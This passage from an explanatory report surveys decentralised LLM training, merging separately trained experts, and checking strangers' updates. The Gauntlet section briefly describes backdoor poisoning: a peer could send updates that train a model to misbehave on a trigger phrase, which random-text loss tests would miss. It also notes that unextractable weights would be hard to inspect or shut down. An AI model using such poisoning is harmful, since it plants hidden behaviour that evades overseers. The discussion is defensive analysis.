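Another approach is to keep the specialists as separate models and combine their predictions. In *Branch-Train-Merge*, Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) first trained one model on mixed text. They then copied it and trained each copy on a different field, such as law or medicine, with no communication between the copies. To predict the next token, the system averages the specialists' probabilities, weighting each specialist according to the probability it gave the text so far. If a legal and a medical specialist start with equal weight, and the legal one gave that text twice the probability, its prediction counts for two-thirds of the average.

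With eight specialists of 1.3 billion weights each, the combination reached a perplexity of 14.6, compared with 16.3 for an ordinary model trained with the same computation. (A perplexity of 16 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens.) Specialisation was essential, since eight copies trained on random portions of the data reached 18.9. In a larger test, 64 specialists of 350 million weights each matched a single model of 1.3 billion weights trained with 2.5 times as much computation.

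Training the specialists never took more than 16 chips at once, while training the ordinary 1.3-billion-weight model took 128. But the shared first phase also took 128, and the best results came when it used 40 to 60 percent of the total computation. Without that phase, averaging the specialists' weights gave perplexities in the thousands, even though they all started from the same random weights.

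*Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) joined separately trained specialist models into one mixture-of-experts model. It then fine-tuned the whole model, so one party again needed a large machine and access to everyone's data.

### FlexOlmo

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, removed the need for joint training. Their method, developed at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute, works like this:

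1. A coordinator trains a public model and gives every data owner a copy.
2. Each owner duplicates the model's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, and places the duplicate beside the original as a second expert. The owner trains only the duplicate and a short list of numbers, r, on private data. Everything else stays frozen.
3. The owners send in their experts and lists, and the coordinator puts them all into one model.

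For each token, the model gives expert i a score of rᵢ · x + bᵢ, where rᵢ is the expert's routing vector and x is the token's current activations, and runs the experts with the highest scores. For the new experts, bᵢ is a negative constant that makes them slightly less likely to be chosen, because each was trained alongside only the public expert and not the other new ones. The experts work together because they were all trained with the same frozen public expert. Without this coordinated training, the average benchmark score fell from 44.4 to 38.8.

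An owner can also withdraw, because deleting their expert and its r removes everything the model learned from their data. Such removal is practically impossible after ordinary training. When Shi and colleagues removed an expert trained on news, the model got worse at writing news and hardly changed on other tasks.

The researchers tested the method with a public model of 7 billion weights and experts for mathematics, programming and educational text. They assembled all the datasets themselves, so none of the data was really private.

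| Model | Average | MMLU | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 | 57.0 | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| Plain average of weights | 39.6 | 54.7 | 17.5 | 8.2 |
| Branch-Train-Merge | 43.4 | 59.6 | 21.2 | 22.3 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 | 59.9 | 50.7 | 17.3 |
| Joint training, same computation, half the data | 46.3 | 57.8 | 49.4 | 22.2 |
| Joint training, twice the computation, all the data | 51.5 | 63.1 | 53.4 | 27.0 |

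FlexOlmo achieved about three-quarters of the improvement from joint training on all the data, and part of the remaining 3.7-point gap comes from joint training's extra computation. At equal computation, FlexOlmo did slightly better than joint training, but each subtask had only 100 questions. FlexOlmo did worse at programming than the programming specialist alone (22.4).

Contributors need little bandwidth. A later version with eight experts has 37 billion weights, which works out at about 4.3 billion per expert. At two bytes per weight, a contributor would upload 8.6 gigabytes once, which takes less than 12 minutes at 100 megabits per second. Training the expert takes about 83 gigabytes of memory, including the frozen model but not activations, so one B200 would be enough.

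Training the public model took three days on 512 H100 chips, or about 37,000 chip-hours. Each expert trained on a twentieth as many tokens. At the hobbyist's price of $2.90 per chip-hour, the public model would cost about $107,000 to train and each expert somewhat over $5,000. The combined eight-expert model is more expensive to run than the public model, since it uses 20 billion weights per token instead of 7 billion.

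### Successors in 2026

FlexOlmo covers pretraining, but models learn many useful skills in later stages of training. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) found that FlexOlmo's frozen layers hinder these later stages. With those layers frozen, reinforcement learning on mathematics produced no improvement. Their method, BAR, unfreezes more of the model at each stage and afterwards averages all the specialists' shared layers. It then trains the router, which chooses experts, on a small sample of data from every field.

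BAR combined experts for mathematics, programming, tool use and safety at the 7-billion-weight scale. It scored 49.1 overall, compared with 50.5 for a model retrained on everything. Plain averaging of specialists trained through the same stages scored only 6.5. BAR's mathematics score was 56.2, slightly above the mathematics specialist's 55.8. This partly answers whether merging works for reasoning models, a question Jaghouar and colleagues left open, although 7 billion weights is a small scale for testing it.

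A project could also improve such a model one part at a time. Replacing the programming expert with a better one raised the programming score by 16.5 points and changed most other scores by at most half a point. But the additions hurt conversation and instruction following, where the starting model scored 48.9, the retrained model 43.2, and BAR 38.7.

*KALAVAI* (Kumaresan, 2026) tested a simpler scheme that runs every specialist on every token and uses a small router to weigh their predictions. Specialists in different languages helped most, because the base model was so poor at some of them. Perplexity in Yoruba fell from 41.9 to 7.7. With three specialists of 410 million weights each, the combination had about the same loss as one 410-million-weight model trained on all the data (2.218 against 2.229). But a centrally trained model with 1.4 billion weights, only slightly more than the combination's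 total, did better. Each added contributor also increases the computation needed to run the combination. To limit this, *FlexMoRE* (2026) gives most contributors a small low-rank expert alongside one full-size public expert.

Companies can use these methods internally too. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a corporate model with 32 billion weights. Its developers trained a separate expert for each kind of reward, then merged the experts' weights. With joint training, they would have had to rebalance all the skills whenever they added one.

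### Adapting a model over slow connections

Contributors who can't fit even one specialist on their own machines would have to split it into a pipeline, which means sending large volumes of activations between machines. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (Ramasinghe, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from Pluralis for this case. The method works on existing open-weight models, whereas the company's earlier compression method requires a model built for it.

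The sender drops a random 95 percent of the activations. Both machines generate the same random pattern, so the receiver can identify the missing ones. The activation gradients sent back use the same positions. On its own, this method badly harms training. In an experiment with a Llama model of about 1.2 billion weights, the score on a programming test fell from 17.7 percent to 7.2 percent.

To correct the errors, one group of machines occasionally trains without dropping anything. Its gradients arrive 20 to 25 steps late, too late to use directly, but they show which directions of change are consistently useful. The other machines strengthen those directions in their own noisy gradients and weaken the rest. This raised the programming score to 20.7 percent, above ordinary training, while the school mathematics score was slightly below ordinary training (34.1 against 37.8). The method works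 because fine-tuning moves the weights in a few directions that change slowly. Pretraining doesn't do this, and Ramasinghe and colleagues don't claim that the method would work there.

Replicas also compress the updates they exchange and send them less often. Over links of 200 megabits per second, the whole system processed 46,500 tokens per second, 42 times the 1,100 it processed without any compression. That baseline is rather weak, because compressing only the replicas' updates already gave 3,600 tokens per second. The new part of the method accounts for a factor of about 13.

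The absolute speed is also low. By the usual formula, 46,500 tokens per second for this model is about 340 teraFLOP per second, slightly more than the theoretical peak of one A100 chip, and the system used 64 of them. A model of this size would also have fit on one chip, so nobody would need to split it. Wider models should make better use of the chips because of the square-cube law. The tests went up to 8 billion weights, and at that size programming scores stayed close to those of ordinary training. However, the tests used data-centre chips with artificially slowed links rather than home machines.

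### Project Tapestry

Project Tapestry is the most ambitious plan for building a model from separate contributions. The AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition with more than 200 member organisations, launched it in April 2026, with Yann LeCun as chief science adviser. According to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry*, partners keep their computers and sensitive data and share only weights, which a central team merges. In return, partners receive an improved base model and the right to make versions they own and control.

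The first test finished on 1 September 2026. BharatGen in India, Monash University in Australia, and sites in Sydney and Virginia trained and tuned shared models without moving any training data. With the same total training, halving the number of merges between the sites made the result about a third worse. The Indian site had faster hardware, finished its data first and took in only a couple of updates from its Australian peer. Training continued when a site disconnected.

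The project also tried to adapt a model to local culture. Further training on culturally grounded text changed the model's answers to surveys about values, but did not significantly change its behaviour in open-ended use.

Sharing only weights doesn't guarantee privacy either. In AI Alliance's *The Week AI Sovereignty Became an Engineering Discipline*, Dean Wampler of IBM lists memorised private data among the hard problems. Shi and colleagues tested for memorisation by giving models the first 32 tokens of documents from the mathematics collection. FlexOlmo reproduced 0.7 percent of the documents nearly word for word, compared with 0.1 percent for a model that hadn't been trained on them.

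According to its technical website, the AI Alliance plans to begin with an existing open-weight model and move to its own base models later. It hopes to train a small one from scratch by the end of 2026. It would attempt a frontier-scale model in summer 2027 at the earliest, if it finds enough chips, data and money.

### New abilities or only adaptations

All the successful methods here begin with a shared model, but the results suggest that contributors can add new abilities as well as adapt existing ones. FlexOlmo's public model could hardly do mathematics until it was combined with a separately trained expert. General ability improved much less. FlexOlmo added 2.9 points on MMLU, compared with 6.1 for joint training on all the data. BAR barely changed knowledge and reasoning, but full retraining barely changed them either, so the narrow data may be more responsible than the method.

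Starting from a shared base model also limits how long a contribution lasts. Morrison and colleagues point out that every expert needs retraining when the base model changes. An open project would have to either keep an ageing base or repeatedly ask its contributors to retrain their experts.

The shared model may not need much training before the specialists branch off, however. Li and colleagues saw large gains when the shared phase took 10 percent of the computation, and Kumaresan's specialists branched off after 7 percent of pretraining. Li and colleagues also added specialists in four rounds, starting new ones from averages of earlier ones, so the shared base could also be built from contributions. If the 10 percent figure held at Marin's scale, the shared phase would take 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, about half the computation that Covenant-72B's participants did over the internet.

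That is a long extrapolation from models with at most 7 billion weights, and most people would still lack the memory to take part. To train even one expert beside a frozen model of Marin's size, a contributor would have to load the frozen model, which takes more than a terabyte of memory at two bytes per weight, or six B200 chips to hold it.

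## Checking strangers' work and gathering enough machines

A company that rents a thousand chips can assume that they will follow its engineers' instructions, but a project that accepts machines from strangers has to use some of its computing to check their work. The project also has to persuade enough owners to take part. This extra work comes on top of any loss of training efficiency, and a company faces very little of either.

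### How one peer can spoil a run

When replicas merge their training, every peer adopts the average of the updates, so one bad update reaches everyone. Suppose 16 honest peers report that a weight should fall by 0.01, and one other reports that it should rise by 10. The average raises the weight by 0.58, which is 58 times the change the honest peers reported and in the wrong direction. If this happens to many weights, the model is ruined and the project has to return to an earlier copy.

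A few peers may deliberately sabotage the training, and a software bug could do the same damage. If peers are paid, some will try to earn money without training, by copying another peer's update or by registering several times and sending the same update under each name.

In June 2025, Macrocosmos invited anyone to help train a model with 15 billion weights, split into five stages. Cruz reports that the system collapsed almost immediately under overload and attacks. A month later, the company went back to a test model a tenth of that size.

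### Gauntlet

Covenant-72B accepted updates from anyone and used a system called Gauntlet to check them. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe how it works. A program called a validator gives each peer a score, which determines whether the peer's updates count and how much the peer earns. The validator does the following:

1. It runs quick checks on many peers. An update must arrive on time and in the right format. Each peer also sends a few of its current weights, which show whether its copy of the model is up to date. In the first live run, every failed check multiplied part of the peer's score by 0.75, so five failures removed more than three-quarters of it.
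2. It tests a smaller number of updates on random text. The result is L(θ) − L(θ − βΔ), where L is the loss, Δ is the peer's update and β is a small step size. If the loss falls from 2.500 to 2.498, the result is 0.002. A harmful update gives a negative number.
3. It looks for copying. Each peer has its own assigned text to train on, and the validator compares how much the update helps on that text and on random text.
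4. It picks the peers with the highest scores, and everyone averages their updates after rescaling any that are unusually large.

A peer's results on the loss test vary a lot between rounds, even if the peer works the same way throughout. The ranking of peers within a round is more reliable, so Gauntlet uses it to keep a running rating for each peer, much like a chess rating.

The test for copying also builds up over many rounds:

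μ ← γμ + (1 − γ) × (+1 if the assigned text improved more, −1 if the random text did)

Here γ controls how slowly old results lose weight. μ becomes positive for an honest peer but stays near zero for a copier, because someone else's update helps no more with the copier's assigned text than with any other text. Each peer's score is its rating multiplied by μ, so a copier earns little even if the copied update is excellent.

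For Covenant-72B, Lidin and colleagues scaled updates relative to the median update size. If every value in the example's rogue update were a thousand times too large, this scaling would shrink its change to the weight from 10 to 0.01. The average would then lower the weight by 0.0088, close to the 0.01 that the honest peers proposed.

Gauntlet's first live run trained a model with 1.2 billion weights over 20,000 rounds. The model scored 51.0 on HellaSwag, the same as a conventionally trained model given the same number of steps, and the two were within half a point of each other on two other tests. This shows that paid strangers can train a sound model, but it is little evidence about efficiency, because nobody knows exactly how much data they processed. The total was somewhere between 100 and 200 billion tokens, compared with 120 billion for the conventional model. Gauntlet pays for better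 updates, so the strangers had a reason to process more data than the standard script required.

Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that a single bad update can do damage before the validator lowers the peer's score, and that some malicious behaviour may go undetected. They simulated a peer that trained on extra data and one with outdated weights, but not a deliberate attack. A patient attacker could send updates that improve the model on ordinary text while training it to misbehave whenever a particular phrase appears. A loss test on random text would almost certainly miss this, because the phrase would rarely appear there.

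Gauntlet also needs spare peers. During Covenant-72B's training, an average of 24.4 peers were active in each round and 16.9 contributed. The project deliberately attracted slightly more peers than it could use, so that others could replace any that left. If each peer had the expected eight chips, about 60 chips were producing updates that never went into the model.

The run's total of at least 70 peers is a count of network identities, so it is also a poor guide to how many independent owners took part. Lidin and colleagues call it a lower bound because identities can change hands, but one owner can also hold several identities.

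### When checking is cheap

Testing an update takes much less computation than producing it. In Covenant-72B, each peer trained on about 12 million tokens per round. If the validator measured the loss before and after the update on 100,000 tokens of assigned text and 100,000 of random text, it would process 400,000 tokens and need no gradients, so the test would take about a ninetieth of the peer's computation.

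In Macrocosmos's system, described in *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025), a validator follows one peer for a while and repeats part of its training to see whether the results match. Checking a step this way takes as much computation as doing it, so the project can check only a sample. It also has to decide how close a match must be, and a peer that finds a better way to train may fail the check. Gauntlet scores an update only by its effect, so peers can experiment.

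Checking a sample works well against people who fake work to get paid. If a validator repeats a random 5 percent of rounds, a peer that fakes 50 rounds has only an 8 percent chance of escaping notice. But a saboteur who needs to send only one bad update will escape notice 95 percent of the time.

Text for reinforcement learning is easier to check. The trainer only needs to score it and confirm that the right version of the model wrote it, since a worker could save money by using a smaller model. Prime Intellect developed a method called TOPLOC for confirming this in 2025 and used it in INTELLECT-2. As the model writes, the worker records the largest activations in its last layer at regular intervals and sends a compact code for them along with the text. The checker runs the finished text through the same model and compares the activations, allowing for small numerical differences between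 chips.

The checker does about as much arithmetic as the worker but finishes much sooner, because it already has all the tokens and can process them together instead of one at a time.

A dishonest worker could still generate the text with a small model and then run it through the large one to get the right activations. So the project must also check that the large model would plausibly have chosen those tokens.

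A training method is generally suitable for strangers' machines when checking a piece of work takes far less computation than doing it. Some of the methods that save the most bandwidth are less suitable by this test. With evolution strategies, a worker can return just a seed and a score, but the only way to check the score is to repeat the trial. If the worker also sends the text that the changed model wrote, checking takes less computation, but the message is much larger.

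Gossip methods such as SPICE have a similar drawback, because they let peers' copies of the model differ. Lidin and colleagues tried allowing this in an early version of Gauntlet. When an update scored badly, they found it hard to tell whether the update was poor or the validator's copy differed from the peer's. They now consider identical copies critical for comparing peers.

Separately trained experts, like those in FlexOlmo, are probably the easiest large contributions to check. A project can spend a few hours testing an expert that took weeks to train, and can remove it if it turns out to be harmful. Hidden behaviour is still a risk, but the project has to look for it only once per expert instead of in every update.

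### Giving contributors a stake

As well as checking for bad work, a project has to give people a reason to do good work. The Covenant-72B project paid its contributors in cryptocurrency. Pluralis wants contributors to share in the income from the finished model, but nobody will pay for access to a model that any contributor can copy and give away.

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to train and run a model without anyone ever having all its weights. The method starts with a pipeline, in which each peer holds only one stage. This alone isn't enough, because an attacker can leave and rejoin under new names until they have collected every stage. By the paper's formula, an attacker who controls a thousandth of the machines in a network with ten copies of each stage has a high chance of getting the full set after about 100 rounds of rejoining.

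The solution is to keep changing the stages so that copies taken at different times don't work together. In a toy model, one stage multiplies its input by 2 and the next multiplies by 3, so the model multiplies by 6 overall. The network picks a random number, say 5, multiplies the first stage by it and divides the second by it. The stages now multiply by 10 and 0.6, which is still 6 overall. Later the network does the same with 4, and the multipliers become 40 and 0.15. A thief who copied the first stage before this change and the second stage after it has 10 and 0.15, which gives 1.5 instead of 6.

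In a real model, the random number is a large matrix, T. The network changes the last weights of one stage, V, and the first weights of the next, U, as follows:

V ← VT, U ← T⁻¹U

The two changes cancel out, because VT × T⁻¹U = VU. The peers then delete T. New participants have to wait before joining, so that an attacker can't collect stages from just before and just after a change and use the known T to connect them.

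This adds very little overhead. With a change every 30 seconds, running a model with about a billion weights took 3 percent longer and needed 10 percent more memory. In training tests, it added 1.6 percent to the time and had practically no effect on the final loss. To simulate a theft, Long and colleagues assembled a Llama model from layers taken at different times, and it performed as badly as an untrained model. Repairing it took at least 60 percent of the computation needed to train an equally good model from scratch.

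All these tests used small models on single machines, so the method could fail in a real network for reasons the simulations left out, such as information leaking through the timing of messages. The method also assumes that most participants are honest.

If it works, the decentralised model will be less open than many company models. The code and data could be public, but nobody could download the weights, whereas anyone can download DeepSeek's. Contributors would give up that openness in exchange for a possible income. Nobody could inspect the weights for safety problems or easily shut the model down. Long and colleagues warn that this could help people who want to run harmful services, and suggest that participants monitor the model's behaviour together.

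### Who controls the network

Payment also gives power to whoever runs the payment system. Covenant-72B used Bittensor, a network that pays participants in its own cryptocurrency, TAO. Each Bittensor project, called a subnet, receives a share of newly created coins, known as emissions.

On 9 April 2026, Covenant AI announced that it was leaving Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports accusations by Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, against Jacob Steeves, who co-founded Bittensor and helped develop Gauntlet. Dare said that Steeves had suspended emissions to Covenant's subnets, taken away the company's control of its own chat channels, shut down parts of its infrastructure and sold tokens to pressure it. Dare also said that Steeves effectively controlled the whole network.

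Steeves denied most of this the next day, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He said he had no power to suspend emissions. He said he had sold some of his tokens in Covenant's subnets because they weren't running, and that this had reduced their emissions as any sale would. He put the sales at less than 1 percent of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He admitted temporarily stopping Dare from deleting posts, which Steeves described as honest criticism. He did not answer the claim that he controlled the network.

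The public evidence doesn't settle who is right about the individual actions, but Bittensor's own documentation supports part of the broader complaint. Bittensor's *Governance* (2024) described a system in which three employees of the Opentensor Foundation proposed changes and a senate of leading participants had to approve them. By mid-2026 the senate was gone. Bittensor's *Governance* now states that three keys held by the foundation control upgrades to the network, and that there is no voting. A project on Bittensor therefore depends on a very small group, though this doesn't prove that Steeves controls the three keys.

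Bittensor has designed a replacement, but its *Governance Plan* (2026), updated in August, lists it as not yet in use. At least two members of a group of three would still have to approve each proposal first. Up to 32 leading investors and subnet owners could then block the proposal if at least 51 percent voted against it. Otherwise, it would take effect automatically.

Gauntlet was itself partly centralized. The validator with the most TAO at stake supplied the list of peers whose updates counted, and all updates passed through Cloudflare's storage. Lidin and colleagues say other validators could help supply the list in future.

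The dispute also showed how unstable this kind of payment can be. TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours of Covenant's announcement and later dropped to about $262. Anyone who earned TAO and paid for chips in dollars lost more than a fifth of their income.

### How many machines could join

Epoch AI estimates that the largest decentralised training runs grew by a factor of 600,000 between 2020 and December 2025, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier training recently grew about 5-fold a year. But the decentralised projects started from almost nothing, and their largest runs were still about 1,000 times smaller than the largest company runs. Epoch put the largest decentralised runs at between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Covenant-72B, still the largest in July 2026, used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is within that range. Growth of 20-fold a year would have multiplied the record by almost six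 in those seven months. This is only weak evidence of a slowdown, because one large run could change it.

Epoch also estimates the speed of Covenant's whole network at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 300 times slower than a leading data centre. This estimate appears to be ten times too high. Under the run's published settings, 20 peers would process 236 million tokens in 20 minutes, which comes to 8.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. The data centre would then be about 3,500 times faster.

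Epoch looks at two projects that attracted very large numbers of machines to see how much larger such networks could become. Folding@home, in which volunteers' computers simulate how proteins move, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second at its peak, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined at the time. A hundred days at this speed would give about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is eight times as much as Marin 535B used and about as much as GPT-4 used.

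This estimate is generous because it assumes that slow connections would not slow training at all. Folding@home divides its work into pieces that volunteers can run separately on ordinary computers. Reinforcement learning workers can operate similarly, but pretraining requires machines to merge their results constantly and needs much more memory. Volunteers on the scale of Folding@home could therefore generate many attempts for a trainer, but would have much more trouble pretraining a large model.

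The other comparison is with Bitcoin, whose mining equipment Epoch values at about $30 billion. The same money would buy roughly a one-gigawatt AI data centre, enough for a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Mining chips can't train models, but the comparison shows how much equipment a payment system can attract.

Bitcoin is also an unusually easy case. Miners compete to find a number that passes a mathematical test, and at the speed Epoch cites, the network makes about 6 × 10²³ guesses in ten minutes. Anyone can check the winning guess almost instantly. Miners don't need large memory or fast connections, and no guess can be subtly harmful. A training network has to spend money on checking that Bitcoin avoids, so it will probably attract less equipment for the same budget.

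From these comparisons, Epoch concludes that the largest networks could become 30 to 3,000 times bigger. With longer training runs, they could use 50 to 5,000 times as much computation per model. Epoch suggests that the current growth could continue for three to six years, but this doesn't fit a rate of 20 times a year, which would reach a factor of 50 in 1.3 years and a factor of 5,000 in 2.8 years.

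### Why idle chips are not available chips

The world has plenty of chips in principle. In December 2025 Epoch counted the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s, while the largest data centres each held about 300,000, less than 2 percent of the total. Many of the others are probably idle for long periods. If a tenth of all the chips are idle at any moment and the owners of one in twenty of those agree to join, about 78,000 chips would be available. That is a quarter of what one large data centre holds, but far more than Covenant-72B ever had.

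Even one in twenty may be optimistic, because many of these chips belong to companies that build their own models. Google is already developing ways to use its idle hardware for its own training. Owners who rent out chips will also compare a project's payment with what other customers offer, and chips that are cheap at three in the morning because nobody wants them may be fully booked by nine.

Interruptible chips, which the cloud company can take back at short notice, suit some methods much better than others. If a Covenant peer loses its chips after 19 minutes of a 20-minute round, its work for that round is wasted. A replacement then has to download the model, which is 144 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. The download takes 38 minutes at 500 megabits per second, or almost two rounds. A reinforcement learning worker that is interrupted loses only its unfinished attempts.

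Macrocosmos' pipelines may cope better than Covenant's scheme when a peer leaves, since other peers can take over, but the company has yet to try this with a model the size of Orion-100B. It plans to introduce mixed hardware first, then interruptible chips, then strangers' machines, and finally home computers.

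## Whether better algorithms help small budgets or large ones

When a new method helps every budget equally, a company with $500 million keeps its 100-fold advantage over a group with $5 million. But some of the most important methods of the past decade seem to have helped larger training runs more.

### Gains that grow with scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) treats a method's compute-equivalent gain as a function of the budget. If the old method needs C FLOP to reach a certain loss, the new one needs C ÷ f(C), where f(C) is the gain. This gain is constant for a scale-neutral method and usually rises with C for a scale-dependent one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) explains that on a graph of ability against the logarithm of compute, a scale-neutral method raises the whole line, while a scale-dependent one makes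 it steeper.

Even a small difference in how steeply loss falls with compute matters over a wide range of budgets. Nobody can predict text perfectly, so a model's loss has a floor above zero, and researchers look at the excess loss above it. Suppose excess loss falls with compute C as C^−0.05 under the old method and as C^−0.06 under the new one. To match the old method's loss at C, the new one needs C^(0.05 ÷ 0.06), or C^0.833. The new method therefore reduces the compute needed by a factor of C ÷ C^0.833 = C^0.167. If one developer has 10,000 times as much compute as another, its reduction factor is 10,000^0.167, or about 4.6, times as large.

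This compares what each developer would save by rebuilding a model it could already afford. Developers mostly spend such savings on a better model, which makes the difference larger. With the new method, a budget of B achieves what B^1.2 did with the old one. The group with $5 million and the company with $500 million used to be 100 times apart. Measured by the budgets they would need to match their new results with the old method, they are now 100^1.2, or about 250, times apart. Both can build better models than before, but the company has gained more.

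By the same arithmetic, small groups have a stronger reason to pool their machines. If a hundred equal groups trained one model together with an η of 0.4, they would have 40 times the useful compute of a single group. Under the new method, that compute would be worth about 84 times as much as one group's budget.

### Where past gains came from

In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues analysed hundreds of language models and estimated that algorithms had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain this figure by testing the innovations directly.

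They started with ablations, changing one component of a model and measuring how much more computation it needed to reach the same loss. The model was a Transformer, the design behind today's large language models, with only 3.6 million weights. Normalisation keeps activations within a steady range, and moving this step from after each layer's main calculation to before it cut the computation needed by a factor of 1.87. A newer way of encoding word order cut it by a factor of 1.44, and changes to the learning-rate schedule cut it by a factor of less than 1.05.

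These gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results for four improvements predicted a combined gain of a factor of 3.55, but replacing all four at once changed the computation needed by a factor of only 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T because its other parts don't suit the engine, so the test would overestimate how much engines had improved. In total, the scale-neutral changes they tested gave less than a tenfold gain.

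The move to the Transformer had a much larger effect. The previous standard design, the LSTM, reads a text one token at a time and carries a limited memory forward. A Transformer can look back at all earlier tokens directly. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a modern Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

In the fitted curves, excess loss falls as C^−0.067 for the LSTM and C^−0.093 for the Transformer. By the calculation above, the gain grows as C^0.28, so it almost doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. A developer with 10,000 times the compute would get about 13 times the gain.

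The other scale-dependent step was a better rule for dividing computation between model size and data. Under the rule that Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, model size grows much faster than training data as the budget increases. A budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP would go to a model with about 50 billion weights, trained on 43 billion tokens. The Chinchilla rule of 2022 increases both at the same rate, usually with 20 tokens per weight, so the same budget would train about 10 billion weights on 210 billion tokens. The two rules give similar results for small budgets, but the older one wastes more and more computation as budgets grow.

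Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023 budgets. They estimated a 352-fold gain from the LSTM to the early Transformer, a 3.7-fold gain from the new data rule, and a gain of about 2.6-fold from everything else. These multiply to about 3,360-fold. The first two gains, which depend on scale, account for 88 percent of the total, measured in orders of magnitude. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain could be only about 20-fold. Developers who kept increasing their budgets therefore gained far more from the same published ideas than those who stayed small.

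The extrapolation is very long, because the largest model in these experiments had 29 million weights, about 1/800 of what Marin 535B uses on each token. If the difference between the two exponents were 25 percent smaller or larger, the total gain could range from 485 to 35,860. LSTMs have also had much less tuning at large scale than Transformers, and better settings might narrow the difference. Nobody knows which data rule many developers followed.

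The paper's estimates have changed considerably. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from August 2026, quotes an earlier version that gave a total gain of 21,400, compared with 155 for a developer who stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The general pattern is better supported than any of these numbers, because the two scale-dependent steps still accounted for most of the progress when the researchers varied the exponents.

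Gundlach and colleagues may have underestimated how much the gains from better algorithms depend on scale, because they counted mixtures of experts as a constant twofold gain. Forethought cites two studies that found larger gains, one sevenfold at 10²² FLOP and the other 20-fold at 10²⁰. The studies differ on the size of the gain, but both found that it grew with compute. Mixtures of experts also need more memory than most small participants have, so they seem to favour large developers for both reasons.

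### Newer methods and better data

Some improvements favour large budgets less strongly. A current example is model growth, in which a model starts training with fewer layers and gets more partway through. The idea is that networks learn simple patterns first and need their full depth only later. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) measured a gain of 1.55 over a standard Transformer at 10²⁰ FLOP. They estimate a gain of 1.8 at 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, where a test model matched the predicted loss curve, and project 2.7 at 10²⁵ FLOP.

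This gain grows by only about 12 percent for each tenfold increase in compute. On that trend, a run the size of Covenant-72B would get a gain of about 2.4, compared with 2.7 for a run 20 times larger. The larger run benefits more, but the difference in gain is small compared with the difference in budget.

In another version, the model passes its activations through the same middle layers several times, and the number of passes increases during training. Its gain at 10²⁰ FLOP was 1.36. It needs no more weights than a standard Transformer, so it ought to suit participants whose hardware has little memory. Chen and colleagues also say that constant gains are more common than growing ones, and give the update rule Muon as an example of a constant gain. With properly chosen settings, Muon improves efficiency by about 40 percent across scales.

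Better data may even favour small budgets. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took one public model recipe and one public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained models on combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per model, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data gave a 12.0-fold gain and newer recipes a 3.7-fold gain. The best estimate for both together is about 15-fold, far less than the 44-fold gain expected from multiplying them.

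A small model has little room for what it learns, so filtering out bad text helps it a lot. A large model can learn from more of the text, and aggressive filtering might leave it with too little. Forethought cites a paper reporting that the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows and eventually disappears. Small developers can download public datasets that have already been filtered, so they can get this gain without repeating the filtering themselves.

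Patel and Han acknowledge that their runs were too small to show many scale-dependent gains. They want to test whether data or recipes matter more at larger scales. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that most of the measured progress may come from better data, but warns that some estimates could change nearly tenfold under different assumptions.

The evidence on reinforcement learning is even weaker. Forethought knows of no conclusive measurements, but expects the gains from it to grow with scale, partly because a model has to solve some tasks before it can learn from its successes. Small groups can avoid part of this problem by starting from a large model that someone else has released, as Prime Intellect did for INTELLECT-3.

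### Whether researchers looked for methods that suit small budgets

Methods may have favoured large budgets because researchers were looking for ones that did. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper mostly about AI systems that speed up AI research. They doubt that past progress had to favour large scales, though they say Gundlach and colleagues have shown "conclusively" that it did. "Conclusively" seems too strong for experiments with such small models.

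AI companies expected to have more compute every year, so they had good reason to look for methods that would work well on larger runs, and much less reason to keep improving what a fixed budget could do. Economists call this directed technical change, meaning that inventors concentrate on what they have the most incentive to improve. If compute stopped growing, researchers might find methods that made better and better use of small runs. Cunningham and colleagues think academic labs already do this to some extent.

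They also mention that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. GPT-2 is tiny by today's standards, so progress towards a small, fixed target can be large. They cite Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of only 1.5-fold a year at small scale, which would come to a factor of 17 over seven years. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because training time also falls when software keeps the chips busier, but the difference is large enough to make the lower rate look pessimistic.

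The methods for training on scattered machines fit the argument fairly well. Pluralis worked on compressing activations because its participants had slow connections, and a company with one large cluster had little reason to do the same. But this doesn't show how much progress a fixed budget allows. There may be fewer good methods for small runs, however hard people look for them.

### Cheaper models and a higher frontier

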